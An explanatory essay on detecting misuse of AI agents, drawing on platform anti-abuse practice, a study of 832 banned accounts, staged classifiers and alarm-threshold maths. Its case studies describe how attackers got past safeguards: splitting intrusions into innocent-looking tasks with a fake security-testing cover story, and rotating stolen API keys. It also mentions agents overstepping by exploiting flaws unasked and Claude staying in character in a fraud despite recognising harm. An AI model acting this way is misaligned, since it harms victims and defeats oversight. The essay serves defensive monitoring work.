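# What platform anti-abuse work teaches about detecting misuse of AI agents

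## How platforms fight abuse, and what an AI provider can see

Trust and safety is the part of an online service that detects and stops abuse by its own users. Social networks, marketplaces and payment firms have developed it over about two decades, mostly to fight spam, fraud and fake accounts, and they now use similar methods. Their software looks for unusual behaviour, scores accounts on the trust they have earned, limits how much one account can do in an hour, groups accounts that seem to have the same owner, and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold.

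AI providers, the companies that run large AI models and sell access to them, now have a similar job. They sell access through their own apps or through an API, an interface that other people's programs call. Many of their customers use the model to run agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a command to run code or send an email, and the result is added to the conversation for the next step. Most agents do ordinary office and programming work, but a few attack company networks. The provider has to find those few among a very large number of sessions, where a session is one conversation or one continuous run of an agent.

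Platforms could usually assume that a legitimate account had a person behind it, so signs of automation often counted as signs of abuse. But an AI provider's customers send programs on purpose. It is an open question which of the platforms' detection tools still work when the visitor is meant to be a program, and the answer differs from tool to tool.

### One message through Facebook's pipeline

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes an anti-abuse system in unusual detail for a public document. The system checked everything Facebook's users did, reading as well as writing. In March 2011 it ran 25 billion checks a day, and 650,000 a second at peak. When a user's action had to wait for a check, the engineers kept the delay under 50 milliseconds.

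When a user sends a message with a link, for example, the system receives a few basic facts about the event and computes features from them. A feature is any property that a program can measure. One is the worst spam score among the web domains in the text. Another is the number of pages that sender and receiver have both liked, a rough test of whether they have anything in common. A third is the number of times anyone has posted the same link in the past hour. Stein's conference slides, *Protecting the Graph* (2011), list the broader families of features: unusual behaviour by a user or an internet address, the reputation of that user or address, facts about the account such as its number of friends, blacklists, and reports from other users.

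Classifiers then turn the features into scores. A classifier is a statistical model trained on past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to be, for example, the work of a fake account. Facebook ran several types side by side.

The policy engine, a layer of rules that analysts write by hand, decides what to do with the classifiers' scores. Stein and colleagues give an example of a rule that sends a private message to the spam folder if it contains at least one link, the fake-account classifier returns more than 0.41 and the bad-link classifier returns more than 0.74. Keeping rules separate from classifiers had two advantages. Rules could handle regional differences in what counts as unwelcome contact, which the engineers thought would only damage a learned model. Rules could also limit a mediocre classifier to the narrow slice of traffic where it was accurate.

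Sending a message to the spam folder is a mild response. Platforms can also block the action, require the user to log in again or solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), or disable the account.

The outcome then feeds back into the system at three speeds. Simple counters change within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Programs that read the stream of logs update the system's data on links and internet addresses in 5 to 10 seconds. Features that need a whole day's data, such as how many different people posted a link, arrive up to a day late. Speed matters because attackers notice when a defence works and change their methods. The policy engine could also exempt a small "holdout" group from a response for comparison. Analysts could then check, for example, whether people turned down the friend requests that a classifier had labelled as unwanted.

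The general design has lasted. Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues, who work on safety at ROOST (a maker of open safety tools), the payments company Block, Discord and Notion, describe a current version in *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*. Software still adds context to each event as it comes in, so "User X posted Y" becomes a post from a two-day-old account with a low reputation and a failed identity check, whose text closely resembles a known bad cluster. A real-time rules engine and a console for human reviewers follow. Shen and colleagues say that methods that rely on repetition have weakened since 2016. A spammer with a language model can make every message unique, and AI agents can open accounts from real browsers with suitably aged cookies.

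### Three root causes of abuse

Stein and colleagues treat spam as a symptom. They trace it to three kinds of account, and each calls for its own remedy.

Compromised accounts belong to real people who have lost control of them through phishing or malicious software. Facebook locks the attacker out and returns the account to its owner. It deletes fake accounts, which attackers create to get around limits on what a single account may do, to inflate a page's popularity, or to approach victims under an invented identity. The remaining group, called "creepers" in the paper, are real users who cause trouble for others, often without knowing it, by sending friend requests to strangers or passing on chain letters. Chain letters sometimes reached 1 to 5 per cent of all user communication within minutes. Facebook responded to creepers mostly with education, which helped substantially with unwanted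 friend requests.

The diagnosis matters because an unwanted friend request can come from a fake account or from a creeper, and deleting the account is the right response only if it is fake.

### What the provider sees

An AI provider's records include the customer's identity (an organisation or a person), payment details and one or more API keys. An API key is the credential a program uses to send requests to the model, and it determines who pays for them. Each request contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model's reply shows the agent's planned next step. Because an AI provider can read this text, it can often see more of what a user is trying to do than most platforms can. A payment firm, for example, sees an amount and a merchant.

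Linking the requests is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares two sources of the company's own data. With Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. On the public API, it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls and examined each one separately, with whatever context came with it.

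The provider also may not know who is asking. End users often reach the model through a developer's product, such as a tutoring app or a legal search tool, which sends all their requests with the same organisation's keys. To help tell these users apart, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled ID that stays the same for each user. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same mechanism for a service that passes requests on to several providers, including Anthropic and Meta.

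Developers have an incentive to send an identifier for each user because of how OpenAI enforces its rules, through escalating responses much like those of Facebook's policy engine. According to the developer documentation, under the checks introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If they continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. With an identifier, OpenAI can restrict a single user instead. It can hold back the answer while it runs further checks or, where it is confident of a violation, permanently block that identifier. So far the documentation mentions such restrictions only for suspicious biological and chemical requests. Developers are responsible for making sure that a blocked user does not open another account.

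An AI provider can see little of what happens after its model replies. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades that its model orders ever take place. It believes that many apparent thefts of data in its sample were security tests, and notes that a person may review an agent's output later. It estimates that 73 per cent of tool calls had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, but these estimates come from a model that read the context around single calls. The company treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Facebook could check its friend-request classifier against what the receiver did, but an AI provider seldom has a receiver to observe.

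Some limits on what a provider can see come from its contracts with customers. Under "zero data retention", an arrangement for business customers with sensitive data, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them, and OpenAI leaves their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Safety systems can still check each request during processing, but they can't compare it with earlier ones.

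### How agent traffic differs

Unlike people using a website, agents don't pause, get tired or do only one thing at a time. But most of their runs are short. In the same study, Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped. The longest runs grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. People also supervise agents less closely as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was above 40 per cent.

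An account that issues commands at machine speed for 45 minutes with nobody at the keyboard would look suspicious on any social network, but it may belong to one of an AI provider's most active customers. Agents can also start other agents, so one person's instruction can become several parallel runs.

Most developers use a ready-made harness, the program that feeds the model its context and carries out its tool calls, instead of writing their own. One such harness is Claude Code. Anthropic drew on about 400,000 of its sessions, from about 235,000 people, for a later study, and put average use at 20 hours a week. A website can detect some bots by their odd browser configurations. But a thief and an honest engineer who both use Claude Code run the same program, so much of what a platform would learn from the device or browser is similar for both. Their work can look similar too, because an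 intrusion consists largely of technical steps that engineers also take, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample.

Challenges such as CAPTCHAs work no better. Attackers could already get past them in 2011. Stein and colleagues describe how the Koobface malware showed the puzzle to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it, which many did. Testing whether an agent on an API is human is pointless, because the customer paid for a program.

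The potential harm from a missed case is probably rising as well. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that tools which act directly (editing files, running code, moving money) rose from 27 per cent of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse is harm that the person controlling the account intends. Misbehaviour is harmful action that an agent takes without the account holder asking for it. Providers now watch for both, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) lists both as risks of the company's strongest models.

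*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case of misuse in which one agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions, in an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Its example of misbehaviour is an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database, which its user did not want. In a real case from March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Prompt injection also counts as misbehaviour, because the person who intends the harm is an outsider rather than the account holder. The outsider hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it.

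Facebook's root causes of abuse apply imperfectly to an AI provider. Accounts that an attacker opens to misuse the service correspond to fake accounts. A stolen API key corresponds to a compromised account. The thief commits the misuse, so a ban would punish the paying customer, who is a victim. The creeper most closely corresponds to an honest customer with a misbehaving agent, but a creeper chose to send the friend request, while the customer may have chosen only to start the program. A platform can therefore learn something about a person from an account's good record, but a provider can learn rather little from it about misbehaviour, since even a bank with a spotless record can run an agent that goes wrong.

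### Four measures of a monitor

A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's traffic and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Four numbers measure how well it works.

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful, before any monitor looks at them.

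Papers use different names for these measures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors of AI misbehaviour, reports a "false alarm rate", which is the false-positive rate, and a "miss rate", which is one minus recall. Pramod and colleagues set the false-positive rate below 10 per cent and measure the recall a monitor achieves, on the grounds that a company can stop or escalate only a small part of its harmless traffic. They avoid measures that depend on the base rate, because misuse is common in benchmarks and rare in real use. A monitor with excellent precision on a test set can therefore overwhelm its operators with false alarms when it is used on real customer traffic.

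### How far monitoring had come by late 2026

By most accounts, the monitoring of AI agents is not very far along. Anthropic called the infrastructure for measuring agents in the real world "still nascent" in February 2026. In July, Srikumar and Nguyen wrote that no mature monitoring yet existed for the volume and complexity of agents then in use. They attributed much of this to cost. Full logs of every model call and tool call are expensive to keep, and the records are scattered among companies that do not share them. Human reviewers are scarce. Automated checking, however, now takes much less computation. Anthropic cut the extra computation for one family of classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flags.

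AI providers do catch people misusing their systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that follows leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The team identifies who is responsible where it can, bans the accounts and passes its findings to the people who build the classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and surveillance to fraud. The company presents these as its most notable cases rather than typical ones. They are good evidence that detection sometimes works, but they don't show how much misuse goes undetected.

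The technical gap that occupied providers most in 2026 was that standard monitors score one agent's context at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, showed on simulated traffic that this fails badly when an attacker spreads a task over many accounts. A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones, so it can't work under zero data retention. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models in June 2026, even for business customers who had been exempt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through.

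In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previewed a system to find patterns across interactions while keeping zero data retention. It acknowledged that OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that, under the new design, OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

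Anthropic then tried to address its customers' objections. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta by 25 November 2026, leave the conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems read them there and open a case file for the customer's security team when they find a suspicious pattern across requests. The file contains no prompts or answers, and no Anthropic employee can read the conversations. Pogorelec reports that when customers use the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems.

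## Behavioural signals: telling abusive agents from busy ones

A behavioural signal is a measurable fact about what an account does, rather than what its owner says about it. Platforms record when an account is active, how quickly one action follows another, the IP address (which shows roughly where a connection comes from) and the configuration of the device or browser. They also compare messages with known spam and look at the order of an account's actions. Logging in from a new country, changing the password and messaging every friend are all ordinary actions, but an account that does all three within five minutes is probably under someone else's control.

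Any of these signals can catch an attacker who doesn't try to hide. Most attackers do try, so a platform needs signals that still work after attackers learn about them.

### Choosing signals that are costly to change

Engineers normally choose a classifier's features by how much they improve its accuracy, but Stein and colleagues argue that this test is incomplete when the people who produce the data want the classifier to fail. People who search the web benefit if the search engine learns their habits, whereas a spammer loses money if Facebook does the same and will change whatever is easiest to change. Because even a very accurate feature is worth little if an attacker can get rid of it in an afternoon, the engineers also considered how hard each feature would be for an attacker to change, and preferred the hardest.

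One example is a phishing campaign on Facebook, an attempt to steal passwords with links to fake login pages. The attackers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, each time to hundreds of the owner's friends. Facebook filtered the messages by text and volume. The attackers responded by varying the channels they used and by breaking up the wording with punctuation, HTML tags and images, which took almost no effort. Facebook then turned to IP addresses and recipients' spam reports, and treated the odd formatting as a sign of evasion. To evade detection by IP address, the attackers needed botnets (networks of infected computers) and relays around the world, which took far more effort than rewording a message.

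A feature can also become easier for attackers to fake over time. Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on IP addresses and the distance between successive logins, until attackers began to log in through proxies and botnets. Malware on the victim's computer made the IP address useless, because the attacker and the owner shared it. The best signal of malware was how other people reacted. Facebook treated a user as infected when a classifier found many of their messages suspicious and many of their friends marked those messages as spam. Attackers tried to manipulate the spam reports too, but it is hard to send spam without annoying the people who receive it.

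### When every customer is a program

AI providers can apply the same rule, but the trade-offs are different. Timing loses most of its value as a signal because agents normally work at machine speed.

How independently an agent works is also a weak sign of abuse. In its study of tool calls on its public API, Anthropic had its model Claude rate each action from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent was acting and how much harm the action could do. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for independence and 1.1 for risk. A group of actions that built hidden ways to steal API keys, disguised as normal development work, also averaged 8.0 for independence, but 6.0 for risk, although many of the riskiest groups were probably tests. Human involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. An alarm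 for unsupervised agents would therefore go off more often for customers with difficult work, whether or not they were doing anything wrong.

Device signals fail because many customers run the same harness. Network origin is still somewhat useful, but thieves can hide among honest users. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist, tracked as GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties and media in the spring of 2026. The activist wrote a scanner that searched public software containers for exposed API keys, then rotated between the stolen keys so that the attack traffic mixed with traffic from the keys' rightful owners. To a provider that looks only at the account, the attacker and the victim appear as one customer, which is much the same problem Facebook had with malware.

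Wording is now the easiest feature to fake, including the purpose a customer states. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms. The attacker kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read at every step. The file began with a cover story about authorised security testing under support contracts. Real penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, could truthfully write the same thing.

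### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best public data on how abusive agent accounts behave. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, where all three authors work, banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts and investigators found others. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it.

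For each account, the researchers produced a summary of the activity, extracted the attack methods from it and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary. The catalogue sorts methods by tactic (the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection) and by technique (a particular way to achieve that aim). This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

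Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. "Threat", worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they seem, any outside intelligence about them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades their skill from the prompts and tool use. "Vulnerability", also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could help with the harm and how easily the interface lets a user automate it. Among interfaces, the API and Claude Code get the most points. "Impact", worth up to 30, combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

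Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead to catch incomplete cases. Someone who has written working malware but has no known victim would get a zero for impact, and a multiplied score would hide a case that the company wants to find early. The drawback is that the score measures how worried a defender should be, not whether an attack will succeed.

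Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Malware development appeared in 560 of them, and 84.4 per cent did something to evade defences. Far fewer used the model after breaking into a victim's network. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised computer to others on the same network, often with passwords or keys found along the way.

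Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts so well. Several related techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. They included dumping stored passwords, logging in to other machines remotely, compressing stolen data and planting web shells (small scripts that let an attacker run commands on a web server). Common techniques such as targeted phishing were about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

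Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that some signals investigators traditionally use are poor guides to risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in risk. Technical skill did no better, with a correlation of 0.28 against the rest of the score with skill excluded. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Claude Code was involved in 80 per cent of the cases, but people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is a little surprising, since the score awards extra points for using the API and coding tools.

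The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also point to a change in what attackers asked for. The use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and the development of malware and other attack tools by 12 per cent. Attackers therefore seem to be moving towards activities that used to distinguish the most dangerous of them.

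### Attackers compared only with other attackers

Lateral movement helps to separate dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones. But the study has no comparison group of harmless accounts, so it doesn't show whether lateral movement also separates attackers from engineers. System administrators also log in to one machine from another all day. An alarm triggered only by lateral movement would have caught just 54 of the study's 832 accounts.

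The weak correlations are also easy to misread because everyone in the sample is an attacker. The median account used 16 attack techniques, which may be far more than an ordinary web developer's account would show. If so, a simple count of these techniques would be a good way to find attackers, but not to rank them. We can't test this with the data because the sample includes no ordinary web developers.

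The sample probably also leaves out the most careful attackers. To be included, an account had to attract attention and leave enough evidence for a detailed summary. Attackers who spread a little work over many accounts, or stopped early, would be less likely to meet both conditions.

The score is also partly circular, because Anthropic's safety classifiers helped to find the accounts and then contributed to their impact scores. If the classifiers miss some kind of attack, accounts that carry it out are less likely to enter the study and more likely to get a low score if they do. The researchers addressed one possible source of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The ranking of the accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. But they also say that lateral movement, password dumping and web shells have the highest risk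 weight per attacker in their scoring, so part of the link between these techniques and high scores may come from the way the score works.

The finding about late-stage techniques is still plausible, since an agent moving through somebody's network is closer to doing damage than one writing code. But it only concerns which banned accounts deserve the most attention. To learn how many honest customers such a signal would flag, a provider would need to measure it on its own traffic.

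### GTG-1002: the highest score with an ordinary list of techniques

One attacker in the study, GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100. Anthropic believes with high confidence that this group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

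The group looks unremarkable on the ATT&CK list. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk attackers had similar profiles and several low-risk ones used more than 30. Its tools were mostly standard open-source programs for scanning networks and cracking passwords, which penetration testers use every day.

The group stood out for the software it built around the model, often called scaffolding. The attackers connected their tools to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving a model access to other programs. Their framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The framework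 kept track of the whole attack, fed the results of one job into the next and could resume the work days later.

In one of the successful break-ins, the agent exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected login keys, used them to move to other machines and gathered tens of thousands of internal records for copying. It decided for itself what to examine next and adapted to systems nobody had told it to expect. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage.

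The campaign made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Human hackers could not have worked that fast, and Anthropic took the speed as proof that an AI was running the operation. But speed can't identify an attack. Neither can long stretches of machine work with short human approvals, because many engineers use coding agents that way. Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. The individual tasks had got past the model's safeguards, but they looked different as part of a sustained attack.

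ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration. It lists what an attacker does at each step, so an agent that chains twelve steps together can end up with the same profile as a person who asks for help with twelve separate scripts. Anthropic has begun talks with MITRE about adding such behaviour to the catalogue. It is also developing its own signals to detect long autonomous sequences of steps, an agent's decisions about where to go next in a network, and attack tools connected through the Model Context Protocol.

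### GTG-15001: a deception outside the conversation

Unlike the intrusions, a fraud that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 involved hardly any steps that a security expert would recognise. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. That is fewer than 100 messages per person, which is hardly suspicious for a chat app.

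The studio's system prompt resembled that of an ordinary role-play or companion service, where users know they are talking to a machine. It told the characters never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls, but a companion app might give similar instructions to keep a character believable. The operation was a fraud because its advertising told users that everyone was human and its payment system charged them for more messages and matches. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any exchange.

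The studio also hired real people and mixed them into the same feed, about one for every three AI characters. These people made the video calls and followed users on social media, so suspicious users who asked for proof could get it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. A monitor that read only the replies would have missed even these signs.

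Behavioural signals from a single session would not have been much use here, because each session was an ordinary romantic chat. The evidence came from facts about the business, such as its app store listings, and from the network of accounts behind it, many of which came through resellers. Anthropic says it often shuts down such accounts through its broader checks for account abuse.

Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it prepared to let Claude operate a computer. In its example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers, and the click is the same in both cases. Because standard classifiers judge interactions one by one, the company adopted hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction so that a monitor can judge many of them together.

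### The signals that survive

The hardest signal for an attacker to change is what the agent does to systems outside the conversation. To steal a database, an agent has to connect to it, log in and copy the data. The attacker can reword the request, invent an employer and switch to another API key, but can't leave out those steps and still get the data. The provider can see these steps in the tool results that go back to the model. This is probably why the late-stage techniques in the 832-account study are promising, despite the problems with the score.

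However, the signal comes late, and it doesn't help detect people who only want the model to write something. Two thirds of the accounts in the study used Claude to develop malware, which can be done without touching a victim's system, and the dating characters never touched one either.

The second signal that still separates abusive agents from busy ones is how their steps fit together. Engineers also read configuration files, find passwords in them and log in to other servers. But it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an agent that repeats this sequence from one machine to the next, at an organisation with no visible connection to the customer, and then compresses whatever it finds. Sequences can also help detect misuse other than hacking. Anthropic banned a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods whose price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed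 mundane. Other documents from the same account openly described a plan to route European products through third countries to avoid trade controls.

Attackers can hide a sequence by splitting it between sessions or accounts, so this signal depends on how well the provider can join the pieces. It will also become less useful for identifying the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic considers late-stage techniques a weakening signal, because more attackers now use them, and expects scaffolding to remain useful for longer. But by September 2026 it was reporting that public frameworks such as PentAGI gave anyone who downloaded them much of what GTG-1002 had built. Good scaffolding is therefore no longer a sign of a well-funded group, though it may still be a useful sign of an attack, since people who download the same framework are likely to produce similar sequences.

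Penetration testers remain the hardest case. They scan the same kinds of systems as criminals, steal passwords in the same way and move between machines in the same order, often with the same tools, but they have the network owner's permission. That permission is in a contract. The traffic contains only the customer's claim to have it, and GTG-1002 faked that claim. Better behavioural signals therefore can't solve the problem alone. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as ransomware development or mass data theft, as the requests come in. It sends riskier work that both attackers and defenders do through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using the models for defence.

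## Alarm thresholds when abuse is rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million sessions a day, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A monitor with 90 per cent recall would flag 90 of the harmful sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 0.9 per cent (90 out of 10,090). If a person needed ten minutes to check each alarm, the provider would need more than 200 full-time reviewers to find those 90 harmful sessions.

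With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Precision reaches 50 per cent when the two terms in the denominator are equal. When abuse is rare, this happens when f is about r times b. Here that is 0.0009 per cent, or one false alarm in about 111,000 harmless sessions. The table keeps recall at 90 per cent and varies only the false-positive rate.

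| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.00005% | 5 | 95% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions, with the original 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, would still have a precision of only 1 per cent. But the original monitor would have a precision of 99.9 per cent on a test set in which half the cases are harmful.

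The monitor is still useful. An alarm raises the chance that a session is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. The provider can now examine the flagged 0.1 per cent of traffic more carefully, and that traffic includes 90 per cent of the harmful sessions.

### Screening in stages

Providers therefore screen in stages. A filter that uses little compute checks everything, a model that uses more compute checks what the filter flags, and a person checks what is left. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones, raising precision to 89 per cent.

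The two models' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If the first flags a penetration tester as a criminal, the second probably will too. The same problem limits the benefit of running the monitor only where abuse is likely. If all 100 harmful sessions were among the 100,000 that involved security work, the original monitor would reach a precision of 47 per cent there, provided that its false-positive rate stayed at 0.1 per cent. That rate would probably rise, because the harmless sessions in that group are the ones that most resemble attacks.

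*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a small language model trained for the purpose reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers found that scores from a probe and a separate language model agreed less than scores from two separate language models, which is probably why the combination works so well.

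Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in "shadow" mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system used 3.5 per cent of the computation of the previous generation. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

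The 0.05 per cent is the share of all queries flagged, rightly or wrongly. The false-positive rate can't be much higher, since the flagged queries include every false alarm. But 0.05 per cent would still be far too high for automatic bans at the illustrative provider. At that rate, the system would flag 5,000 sessions a day there, and at most 2 per cent of those flags could be right, because only 100 sessions are harmful. The rate is tolerable in the system's actual use because it responds to a flag by refusing an answer and leaves the account alone.

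Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a true false-positive rate, measured on agents. In auto mode, the coding agent works without asking its user to approve each step, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. However, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Those miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the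 user.

These error rates are per action, and an agent takes many actions. If mistakes were independent and the false alarm rate were 0.4 per cent, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have about a one in three chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A monitor that looks precise on single actions can therefore interrupt a large share of long sessions.

Human reviewers make errors too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's requests. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were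 not trained investigators, and Anthropic was making a case for its product. But an investigator working through a queue in which 99 alarms out of 100 are false is in a fairly similar position, so I expect some of the same fatigue.

### How certain to be before acting

How sure a provider should be before it acts depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a case is abuse, C the cost of acting against an innocent customer and H the harm of letting real abuse continue. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it is a mistake only if the customer is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pH. Acting is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

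p > C / (C + H)

If missing abuse and acting wrongly do equal harm, the provider should act when the probability of abuse is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful action, it should act above 1 per cent. After an alarm from the illustrative monitor, the probability of abuse is about 0.9 per cent, so a response is justified only if a miss would do at least 111 times as much harm as a wrongful response. A two-second delay easily meets that condition in most cases, but closing a company's account usually doesn't.

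The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 investigation into Meta. According to internal company documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain that they were committing fraud. In the formula, a 95 per cent threshold means that C is 19 times H, so Meta was acting as if one wrongful ban did as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. If the scores were accurate, advertisers rated at 90 per cent kept their accounts even though nine out of ten of them were frauds.

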